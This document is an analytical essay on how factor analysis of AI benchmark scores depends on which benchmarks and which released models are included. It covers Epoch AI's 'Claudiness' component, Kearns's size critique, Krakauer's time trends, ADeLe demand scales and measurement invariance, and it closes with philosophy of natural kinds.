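Benchmark scores may also correlate because the companies building the models try to improve everything at once, an explanation that has no parallel in human intelligence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) contrasts this explanation with a common cause by describing two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, and everything improves. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and improving each takes completely separate work. Developers do all this work because customers want models that can do many things.

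AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early language models, trained only to predict ordinary web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which fits the deep world.

Epoch AI ran a PCA on the scores behind its capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. It kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used the best score when a model had several reasoning settings. It converted percentages to log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, and then filled each gap in the table with an average of the five most similar models' scores, giving closer models more weight.

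The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30. The second was borderline by parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. The second component had positive weights for tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights for tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

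Epoch AI treats this "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on coding and agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The way Epoch AI filled in missing scores makes the evidence even weaker. Claude models probably resemble one another, so a missing Claude score would often have been estimated from other Claude models, which would strengthen any Claude component. A second component does count against the strict deep world, where models can differ in only one way, but it is compatible with a milder version in which a strong general ability exists alongside a few specialities.

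The large first component can't be used to tell which of the two worlds we are in because, as Epoch AI says, benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual new benchmark also correlates with the general dimension, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

### Training one ability

A correlation of 0.6 between every pair of benchmarks could come from a common cause with loadings of 0.77, from tests that each use 60% of a pool of elements, or from abilities that strengthen one another by the right amount. It could also arise if 60% of the variance in every skill reflected how much a developer spent on all of them. Testing more models would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise. Kovacs and Conway quote a mathematical result that no statistical method can distinguish sampling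 from a general ability. Correlations can still rule out particular versions of these explanations. For instance, van der Maas and colleagues note that if each ability helped only the next one in a circle, the correlations would not match any factor model.

The explanations differ more in what they predict if a developer trains a model on mathematics alone:

| Explanation | Expected effect on other benchmarks |
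|---|---|
| Common cause | If the training raises the general ability, all scores rise in line with their loadings. If it only teaches mathematics, the others stay put. |
| Sampling | Each score rises according to how many of the improved elements that benchmark uses. |
| Mutualism | Other abilities improve less than mathematics, and only as training on them continues. |
| Process overlap | Little changes unless the training also improves a general process such as following instructions. |
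| Developers improving everything | Nothing changes, because the other abilities need their own work. |

A single result could still be ambiguous. In the example with 100 elements, training that improves every element the mathematics test uses would improve 36 of the 60 elements the science test uses, so science would gain 60% as much as mathematics. A common cause could also explain this result if the training improved both general ability and mathematical skill.

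Training copies of the same model on different subjects would be more informative. If a common cause explains the spillover, training on algebra or on history should help other benchmarks in the same proportions, set by their loadings. If sampling explains it, algebra might help physics and history might help law. Developers would have to test the copies on benchmarks far from both subjects, because scores on closely related benchmarks could rise together under almost any theory.

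### Scale as a common cause

A defender of the common cause can reply that scale is clearly one, whatever psychologists decide about human minds. Larger models trained with more compute tend to do better at almost everything. Scale is real, it differs between models, and developers can change it, though it isn't an ability. Jensen thought of general intelligence in a similar way. According to Kovacs and Conway, he denied that it was a mental process and suggested that it reflected something like the speed of mental operations, which would affect every ability.

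This reply counters the claim that the general factor corresponds to nothing outside the statistics, but it doesn't justify calling the factor "reasoning". On Borsboom and colleagues' causal account, a benchmark whose scores varied only because of scale would be a valid measure of scale, a quantity the developer already knows.

In Ilić and Gignac's data, scale (number of parameters) also accounts for only 29% of the variance in the general factor, and they accept that other characteristics must matter. Controlling for scale would show whether a general factor remains, but not how scale produces its effects. A larger model might do better because it has learned more elements, in which case scale and sampling would be part of the same explanation. It might instead be better at keeping track of instructions.

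How scale raises benchmark scores matters when a developer wants to remove one capability. Suppose the developer replaces the virology papers in a model's training text with the same amount of other text. The model's size and compute stay the same, so scale alone gives no reason to expect its scores to change. Sampling predicts that virology scores will fall, along with scores on any other benchmark that uses what those papers would have taught.

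## How the choice of benchmarks shapes the factors

A factor can reflect only what the benchmarks in the battery measure. For example, a developer who removed virology papers from a model's training data would see the effect only if the battery contained a test that depends on them. Factors also depend on how many benchmarks cover each subject, which rarely has anything to do with the models.

### Four more mathematics tests

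Suppose a battery has two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. Benchmarks on the same subject correlate at 0.8, and benchmarks on different subjects at 0.4. The first component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.6, which is 65% of the variance, and it gives each benchmark a weight of 0.5.

Now add four more mathematics benchmarks with the same correlations. By symmetry, the six mathematics benchmarks have one weight, *a*, and the two coding benchmarks have another, *b*. These weights and the eigenvalue *λ* must satisfy

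*5a + 0.8b = λa* and *2.4a + 1.8b = λb*

The larger solution is *λ* = 5.52, or 69% of the variance in eight benchmarks.

| | Two mathematics, two coding | Six mathematics, two coding |
|---|---|---|
| First component's share of variance | 65% | 69% |
| Weight of each mathematics benchmark | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Weight of each coding benchmark | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Component's correlation with each mathematics benchmark | 0.81 | 0.90 |
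| Component's correlation with each coding benchmark | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Second eigenvalue | 1.00 | 1.28 |

An analyst would now describe the general dimension as mostly mathematical, even though the models haven't changed. The ranking of models can change too. For example, one model might be a standard deviation above average on every mathematics test and average at coding, while another has the opposite profile. Both score 1.0 on the first component of the small battery, but on that of the large battery the model that is better at mathematics scores 2.3 and the other scores 0.5.

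Even the number of factors changes. Kaiser's rule gives one factor for the small battery and two for the large one.

An analyst who fits two correlated factors avoids these problems. In both batteries, each benchmark loads at 0.89 on the factor for its own subject, and the factors correlate at 0.5. But the analyst must know that there are two groups and have at least two benchmarks in each.

### Redundant benchmarks

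Real batteries contain a lot of repetition. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* measures it with "effective dimensionality", the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. This equals 1 if a single component explains everything, and the number of benchmarks if they are all uncorrelated. In the example it is 2.04 for four benchmarks and 1.98 for eight, so the extra mathematics tests add no further dimension.

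*BenchScope* (2026) gives the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard an effective dimensionality of 1.66, based on 4,576 models. BBH, a mix of difficult tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, rank models almost identically, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 in seven groups of models. Removing IFEval, which tests instruction following, changes the figure more than removing any other benchmark. When the researchers split the benchmarks into 43 subtests, the figure rose to 4.5, though they had data for only 188 models. Effective dimensionality therefore depends partly on what counts as a single test.

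There is also repetition within individual benchmarks. *metabench* used data from more than 5,000 models to reduce six benchmarks with 28,632 questions to less than 3% of their original size. The short version lowers the cost of testing and reproduces each benchmark's score with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points.

They also found one common factor, which correlates at 0.94 with the total score. This is weaker evidence for a single ability than it sounds, because any broad dimension will resemble the sum of the scores it came from. In the example with six mathematics and two coding benchmarks, the first component correlates with the total at more than 0.99, although the benchmarks measure two abilities that correlate at only 0.5.

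### Saturated benchmarks and their replacements

A benchmark saturates when the best models come close to its maximum score. As the differences between their scores shrink, there is less variation to correlate with scores on other benchmarks. Krakauer calls the result a "moving battery" because the set of tests that still separate models keeps changing.

Saturation can weaken the correlation between benchmarks even if the abilities they measure are as closely related as before. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 because a common ability accounts for 80% of the variance in each. If saturation halves the standard deviation due to that ability, the variance it contributes falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If the other 0.2 of the original variance stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

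One of Krakauer's main results is that, on four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He links the fall to models specialised in reasoning. Benchmark saturation could explain some of it, and four models provide very little evidence either way, because random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component that accounts for about 60% of the variance.

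Krakauer also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, and suggests that coding and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But MMLU-Pro is recent, so mostly newer models have taken both tests, and the best of these already score near the top of HumanEval, which may lower the correlation.

Designers usually respond to saturation by writing questions that current models get wrong. This restores the variance in scores, but the choice of questions now depends on which models the designers tested. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of a pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the designers keep only the questions that A gets wrong, A will score 0% on the finished benchmark and B will score 60%, even though they did equally well on the full pool. Several benchmarks filtered against A would all put it at the same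 disadvantage. A factor analysis could then find a dimension that separates A and closely related models from other models, and researchers would probably label that dimension an ability.

### Abilities or test formats

Desai and colleagues found that a shared format between benchmarks predicts similar model rankings better than a shared concept does. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scores also depend on the prompt and on how the evaluator extracts the answer, and that reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can change a model's performance.

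Guessing also adds noise to scores. A common correction subtracts the chance score and rescales the rest, so that 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), corrected leaderboard scores gave a more reliable general factor (0.79) than raw scores did. The gain must come from nonlinear steps, such as counting every score below chance as zero, or from correcting subtests separately before averaging them, because simple rescaling leaves correlations unchanged.

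Answers to individual questions make it easier to see how far factors follow the tests they came from. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions from metabench. They set the number of factors at three, because the result was then stable across random splits of the data and easy to interpret, and rotated the factors towards simple structure. The loadings largely followed the source benchmarks:

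- Questions from GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, loaded most strongly on a factor that Huang and Gu call quantitative reasoning.
- HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense, dominated a factor they call procedural commonsense.
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, loaded most strongly on a factor they call misconception resistance.

Two of these factors are nearly the same as single benchmarks. GSM8K, which tests mathematics, was the only one of the six source benchmarks that required models to write an answer instead of choosing one. A factor for mathematics and a factor for written answers would therefore look much the same in this table.

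More varied questions could separate the two explanations. MMLU includes multiple-choice questions on school mathematics. If these load with GSM8K, the factor is probably a mathematical ability, and if they load with the rest of MMLU, it may be a format. Written-answer questions about history would provide the opposite check, because they share GSM8K's format but not its subject. The commonsense factor is somewhat more likely to be an ability, because it covers two benchmarks with different tasks. Multiple choice alone can't explain it, since MMLU has that format too.

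Sources may matter less in other data. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the benchmark labels, their statistical models fitted almost as well. Even where a factor is an ability, 858 questions may not be enough to rank AI models on it. Huang and Gu calculated a range of plausible ranks for each of the five highest-scoring AI models on each factor. Every range included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of places.

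### Easy for people, hard for models

Some combinations of tests can't fit on a single scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model scores above 50% on a benchmark only if its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Most people score near 100% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles about coloured grids, and near chance on graduate-level science questions such as GPQA, while many models do the reverse.

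To fit the people's scores, the difficulty of ARC-AGI must be below their capability and that of GPQA above it, which makes GPQA the harder test. To fit the models' scores, ARC-AGI must be harder. No pair of difficulties fits both groups, and collecting more scores would not change that.

A 2026 rebuild of the index avoids the contradiction by using four abilities. It also includes nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The predicted score is

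*score = g + (1 − g)σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)*

Here *θ₁* to *θ₄* are the test-taker's abilities, *a₁* to *a₄* are the benchmark's loadings (all positive), *d* is its difficulty, and *g* is the score from pure guessing, such as 0.25 on a four-option test. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
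|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, and VPCT, which asks where a falling ball will land | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since nobody has run these tests on the best models |

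The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did, but the particular axes are less certain. Only 6% of the cells in the table contained a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. The runs agreed on the axes only when both assumptions were in place. With three axes instead of four, they disagreed even then.

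The last axis also seems to reflect the choice of benchmarks. Developers last ran the benchmarks most typical of this axis on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and many of those models already scored around 90%. These benchmarks may group together because of their age as much as any shared skill.

### What no benchmark measures

Extracting more factors can't recover a trait that no benchmark in the battery measures. Suppose two models each answer 60% of a test's questions correctly, but on the rest the first makes up answers while the second declines to answer. A benchmark that counts only correct answers scores them equally, although the second is much safer to consult about medicine. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis that penalises made-up answers, would score the second higher. But if it were the only test of this kind in the battery, a factor analysis would treat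 the difference as variance specific to that benchmark.

Guessing is arguably a tendency rather than an ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring such propensities in AI as well as capabilities. A battery that contains only accuracy scores will mostly miss propensities, however many factors the analyst keeps.

### Defining abilities by what tasks demand

The main reply to these problems is to stop extracting abilities from correlations. The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, proposes defining abilities in advance by what a task requires of anyone who solves it. The team argues that factor analysis has worked for people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling diverse tests, and that AI evaluators have neither advantage.

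They also argue that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three abilities and that their performance is uneven across tasks. This argument is weaker, because a factor model includes unique variance for each benchmark, so an AI model can score high on the general factor and still fail particular tests.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe the team's method, which is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels":

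1. Researchers write a rubric for each of 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two record how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.
2. A language model rates every question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Working out what follows from "all A are B" and three similar premises might be a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other people's minds.
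3. The evaluators give the questions to the model they want to test. For each level of a scale, they look only at questions with no higher demand on any other scale, and record how often the model succeeds.
4. They fit a logistic curve to these success rates. The model's ability on the scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Zhou and colleagues applied this method to 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using GPT-4o as the rater. On a sample of questions, agreement between its ratings and the consensus of five human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. All five human raters co-wrote the paper, so other people might interpret the rubrics differently.

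The method addresses the problem of added benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would bring its accuracy below 40%, but would not change its success rate at each difficulty level, so its ability would stay the same. The estimate does not use other models' answers.

The ratings show that a benchmark's name is only a loose guide to what it tests. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of the 20 benchmarks placed a wide range of demands on the abilities it is supposed to test and low demands on everything else. None met both conditions. For instance, the questions in a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning differed mainly in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required.

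### Who chooses the scales

Someone still has to choose the 18 scales. The ADeLe Team reply that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers check how well the scales predict success. To check this, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each model, using only the questions' ratings as input. The 2025 preprint of the same work, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, also gives results for smaller sets of ratings. The table shows the AUC, where chance is 0.5.

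| Ratings used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All except unusualness, length and guessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The 18 scales predicted well. A Llama model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the full text of the questions matched them on familiar tasks, but did slightly worse on new tasks (0.79) and much worse on new benchmarks. Two rival sets of categories also predicted less well than the 18 scales, so the choice of categories isn't completely arbitrary.

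Six ratings predict almost as well as 19. This supports the team's claim that the exact choice of ratings hardly affects prediction, but it also means that predictive accuracy can't show which set of abilities is right. On familiar tasks, three ratings that describe no cognitive ability achieve more than two thirds of the full set's improvement over chance.

The preprint acknowledges that the ability estimates still depend on the battery, specifically on how demands correlate across its questions. The same model could get different logical reasoning scores from two batteries if the hardest logic questions in only one of them also require advanced physics. Zhou and colleagues also left out benchmarks on which models such as GPT-4 scored above 75%, and had only about 300 questions to measure how well models understand other minds.

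The scales still depend partly on a human population. Zhou and colleagues defined the levels by how many people could solve a question, with roughly a tenth as many able to do so at each level as at the one below, but have not yet calibrated this against real data. They also include only abilities that people can understand and describe in plain language, and expect to add more as AI changes. If models have an ability that people have no concept of, no rubric will cover it, and its effects will appear as unexplained successes and failures on the other scales.

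## How the population of released models shapes the factors

The choice of models matters as much as the choice of benchmarks, because the same benchmarks can produce different factors with a different set of models. Psychologists can test a random sample of a population, such as the ten-year-olds in one country, and generalise to the rest. Researchers analyse the language models that developers chose to release and somebody then tested, which are not a random sample.

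### Relatives and survivors

Many of these models are closely related. A company trains a base model, other people adjust copies of it for conversation, coding or another language, and each copy gets its own row in the table. Kearns counts only 64 architectures among the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. This count understates the variety, because developers can train very different models with the same architecture. But Hardy and colleagues found that the contributor also affects the scores.

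Copies give extra weight to the models people copy most. If a popular base model is good at mathematics and bad at following instructions, hundreds of copies of it will lower the correlation between those two abilities across the whole table.

Copies also make the sample look larger than it is. When survey researchers estimate an average from people in equal groups, they find the effective sample size by dividing the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between members of the same group. If the leaderboard's 4,576 models formed 64 equal groups with a *ρ* of 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 126. Correlations need a different correction, but a similar problem affects parallel analysis. In random scores on 19 tasks, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.13 for 4,576 models and 1.93 for 126, so a weak factor could easily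 pass the threshold for 4,576 models but fail the one for 126.

Release decisions distort the table too. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. Suppose that mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.5 among all the models that developers train, that both follow a bell curve, and that developers release the half with the highest combined scores. Among the released models, the correlation is only 0.04. A released model that is weak at mathematics must be strong at coding, because otherwise its developer would not have released it. This almost cancels the original correlation.

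Over several years, release decisions have the opposite effect. As Krakauer explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so late models are better than early ones at everything.

### Two generations

Suppose a table lists mathematics and geography scores for two equally large generations of models. Within each generation, the two scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The newer generation's mean is 4 points higher in both subjects.

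1. The overall mean lies halfway between the generations, so each generation's mean is 2 points away from it. This adds 2² = 4 to the variance of each score, for a total of 5.
2. The covariance is the average product of the two scores' distances from their overall means. Differences within a generation contribute nothing, because the scores are unrelated there. The generation means contribute 2 × 2 = 4 for the new models and (−2) × (−2) = 4 for the old ones, so the covariance is 4.
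3. The correlation is 4/5, or 0.8.

With ten benchmarks like these, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, and the first component would account for 82% of the variance. In either generation alone, it would account for 10%, apart from chance variation. Parallel analysis would still retain this component, because it only tests whether correlations could be due to chance, and these are not.

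The size of the effect depends on the mix of models. With a gap of 2 points instead of 4, the correlation is 0.5. With a gap of 4 points but nine old models for every new one, it is 0.59. Analysts can therefore strengthen or weaken a general factor by changing how many old models they include.

A correlation of 0.8 could mean that the new models have more of some general ability, which all the models in a generation share equally. It could also mean that developers improved mathematics and geography separately between the two generations. Either way, the factor would predict scores well across the whole table but would be useless for choosing between two new models, because a new model's mathematics score doesn't help predict its geography score. Real models are less extreme, but the example shows why Epoch AI warns about high correlations between benchmarks that span many years.

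### Is the general factor just size?

Models also differ in size, and Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies, including Ilić and Gignac's "artificial general ability", is an "illusory" proxy for size. The evidence comes from 19 multiple-choice tasks in BBH, the leaderboard's set of difficult problems. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, working out who is lying and tracking objects as people swap them. After dropping 181 models with incomplete results, Kearns had 4,395 left, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters.

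The rank correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64. It was highest, at 0.93, between two tasks that involve recalling details from lists, and lowest, at 0.11, between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. Kearns then used a logistic curve to predict each task's scores from the logarithm of model size, and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis supported five factors before this adjustment and six after it.

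Controlling for model size removed a quarter of the average correlation between tasks and a fifth of the first eigenvalue. If size alone explained the correlations, they should have dropped to about zero.

The curves for individual tasks also suggest that size alone doesn't explain the correlations between tasks. Size explained 12% of the variance on the task least related to it and 52% on the task most related to it. If two tasks correlate only through size, their correlation is roughly the product of their correlations with size. Even if size explained 52% of the variance on both tasks, that product would be √0.52 × √0.52 = 0.52, which is less than the average correlation Kearns observed.

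A defender of the claim could reply that parameter count is a crude measure of scale, because models of the same size can train on very different amounts of text. Controlling for training compute might remove more of the correlation. But this would support a different claim, that the factor reflects all the resources developers put into training a model.

Kearns's main argument relies on a new statistical model, the structured capabilities model. In it, an AI model's level on each factor is

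*f = w log n + ε*

where *n* is its number of parameters, *w* is the effect of size on that factor, and *ε* is the part that size doesn't explain. The factors then produce the benchmark scores in the usual way, with an error for each task.

Kearns also transformed the scores to match the curved relation between ability and success. If *s* is the score and *c* is the score from guessing, the transformed score is essentially log[(*s* − *c*)/(1 − *s*)]. On a task with two answer options, scores of 75%, 90% and 99% become 0, 1.4 and 3.9, so differences near the top count for more.

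| Scores | Size in the model? | Share of common variance, largest factors | Variance in each factor explained by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | No | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

The middle row shows that transforming the scores was enough to break up the dominant factor, and that adding size then changed almost nothing. This undermines Kearns's conclusion, drawn from comparing the first row with the last, that including size exposes the dominant factor as an illusion. Kearns does not give the shares for untransformed scores with size included, which would have shown the effect of size alone. The new factors are no freer of size than the old one, since in both of the lower rows one factor follows size more closely than the dominant factor did.

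A more even split also doesn't rule out a general ability. Kearns's factors can correlate with one another, and the example of algebra, geometry, history and geography showed that correlated factors can fit exactly as well as a general factor plus a contrast. The average correlation is still 0.48 after controlling for size, which suggests that something general remains.

Including size does improve AIC and BIC, two indices that balance fit against complexity. This shows that size helps explain the scores, but not that it explains what the scores have in common.

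Kearns interprets the three largest factors as abilities that appear in turn as models get larger. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second covers tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third, found mostly in the largest models, covers tracking a situation over several steps. This interpretation is plausible, but because the factors appear at different model sizes, they could partly reflect how hard the tasks are.

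In the last test, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated five capabilities from the other 18, and fitted a regression to the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the missing task. Kearns then used the regression to predict the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156 for the structured capabilities model and 1.473 for the method of observational scaling laws, which uses principal components. The structured capabilities model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks.

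Kearns reports that this difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). The test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same tasks. Comparing them task by task gives a *p* of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. One task, working out when someone was free, accounts for 70% of the total difference. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

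Size alone predicted far worse, with an error of 3.561. Something that was only a proxy for size should not predict much better than size itself, which researchers can measure exactly. The comparison is uneven because the other methods used five dimensions, but it is another reason to doubt that the general factor measures only size. Size is probably an important cause of the factor, and Kearns is right that analysts should model it explicitly.

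### The rise and fall of a general factor

If the general factor depends on which models are in the table, it may also change over time. Krakauer divided models into four periods and ran a separate PCA on each, using tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, harder mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
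| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers first built larger versions of the same design and later began to specialise in reasoning, coding and tool use. That may be what happened, but the fall to 64% is very weak evidence for it, since random scores for four models would give a share almost as high. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to test the last period's structure.

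The fall between the middle periods has better support. In Krakauer's analysis that includes GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between these periods, with seven models in each. He attributes the whole fall to real divergence between models, arguing that hardly any general improvement can occur within one period.

However, the earlier period lasted 13 months. It included Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models with complete results, and GPT-4, which scored 58 on a scale where Llama was 0 and the best model was 100. A wide range of overall strength raises the first component's share, just as the gap between generations did in the example. Correlations from seven models are also very imprecise. A sample correlation of 0.90 between two benchmarks would have a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.99.

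Pooling models from different periods hides any decline in the first component's share of the variance. When Krakauer added models to the four-benchmark table in order of release, the share never fell below 90% and ended at 93.3%, because the older models kept it high regardless of the pattern among the newest ones.

To see how much of the pooled factor came from general progress, Krakauer removed a linear time trend from scores on each of the five benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each. Without the trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77% and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, but all ten correlations stayed positive. Zhu also found a large first factor after adjusting for release date. Improvement between model generations therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't account for most of it.

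What remains after Krakauer controls for release date may still partly reflect size, since developers often release large and small models at the same time. He had parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models. Kearns controlled for size but not release date. Controlling for both in the same table would be a better test than either adjustment alone.

Krakauer also argues that models make trade-offs beneath the general factor, for example between knowledge and coding. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But with five benchmarks, removing this component forces the average to about −1/4 even if models make no trade-offs. The component weights the benchmarks almost equally, so once it is gone, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a positive score on one benchmark must be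 offset by negative scores on others.

Harder mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59 after the adjustment, which Krakauer interprets as a reasoning group. But when he analysed the two middle periods separately, the correlation fell from 0.92 in the first to 0.13 in the second. He suggests that developers may have separated the two skills, but seven models may also be too few to measure the relation.

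### Does the test still measure the same thing?

Comparing groups on a factor makes sense only if the tests measure the same thing in both, a condition that psychologists call measurement invariance. In a one-factor model with an intercept,

*xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢ f + eᵢ*

each benchmark must have the same loading *λᵢ* and the same intercept *τᵢ* in both groups. The intercept is the expected score of a model whose ability is zero. When invariance holds, two models with equal ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to.

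Leaked test questions can break this condition. Suppose a benchmark has a loading of 0.8 for both old and new models, but the new ones were trained on some of its questions, which raises their intercept by 0.4. A new model with an ability of 0 then has the same expected score as an old one with an ability of 0.5. An analyst who assumed invariance would mistake the effect of the leak for greater ability.

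Psychologists usually check invariance in steps. They first ask whether the tests form the same factors in both groups, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the intercepts are. The two-generation example shows why analysing each group separately matters, since the pooled table has a strong general factor that neither generation has by itself.

Krakauer suggests that general intelligence, as benchmarks measure it, meant something different after reasoning models and tools arrived, which is a claim about invariance. He found that the first component's weights rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added to the table. The old and new weights would still score models almost identically, since their cosine is 0.994, where 1 means identical. Dropping DeepSeek V3 from the final table also rotated the weights by 5.6 degrees, so one unusual model could account for the result.

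Invariance is harder to establish between models and people, and the clearest failures so far involve personality questionnaires. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two established questionnaires to people and to three language models. They found different factor structures in the two groups and concluded that the questionnaires don't validly measure similar traits in models, and that models may not have those traits at all.

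Earlier work had found similar problems. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Dorner and colleagues gave three models a questionnaire on five broad personality traits. The models tended to agree with statements regardless of content, even when two statements contradicted each other, and their answers did not show the human five-factor structure. The answers could still look reliable on Cronbach's alpha, a common index of how consistently the items in a scale go together, so an analyst who checked only alpha could have missed the failure. Other researchers found that rewording a prompt could reverse a model's personality profile.

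These results may not extend to exams. A model can describe itself on a personality questionnaire as having a trait it lacks, while an exam question has a correct answer. But exams can also fail to measure the same thing in models and people, as shown by ARC-AGI and GPQA, whose order of difficulty for models is the reverse of that for people.

Researchers can also look for such differences one question at a time. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Faktor and colleagues adapt a method that test designers use to find questions that are unfair to one group. Test designers usually match test-takers on overall ability, then compare their success on each question. Suppose that among test-takers who scored 70% on an exam, 80% of the students but only 30% of the chatbots answered a graph-reading question correctly. The question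 would be measuring something on which the two groups differ, even though their total scores are equal.

This method works best when most questions are comparable for chatbots and students. If nearly every question favoured chatbots, for instance because the exam rewards memorised facts, the totals would be biased too, and matching on them would hide the problem. Having the same total as a student would also be a poor reason to give a chatbot that student's job. Employers can rely on exam results because people who do well on the exam have tended to do well at related work, but separate evidence is needed to show that the same is true of models.

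## Natural kinds, property clusters and arbitrary groupings

Philosophers have long asked whether a category marks real structure, summarises things conveniently or groups them arbitrarily. They have mostly asked this about chemical elements, species and diseases, and their answers depend on what people can infer from a category.

The category of round and green things includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. If you know only that something belongs to this category, you can infer almost nothing about it beyond its shape and colour. But if you know that a sample is beryllium, you can infer that it melts at 1,560 kelvin, because other samples did.

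### Categories that support inference

Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, calls a category projectable relative to a property if we can legitimately infer that its members have the property. Trivial inferences don't count. For example, his laptop and a pineapple he bought each have a mass of one kilogram. We can infer that each has a mass of less than two kilograms, but nothing more interesting.

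A perfect record so far doesn't make a category projectable. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Khalidi suggests that one sign of a genuine property is that it occurs together with other properties, though he admits that a sceptic could redefine those properties to match "grue". He doubts that the puzzle has a satisfactory solution.

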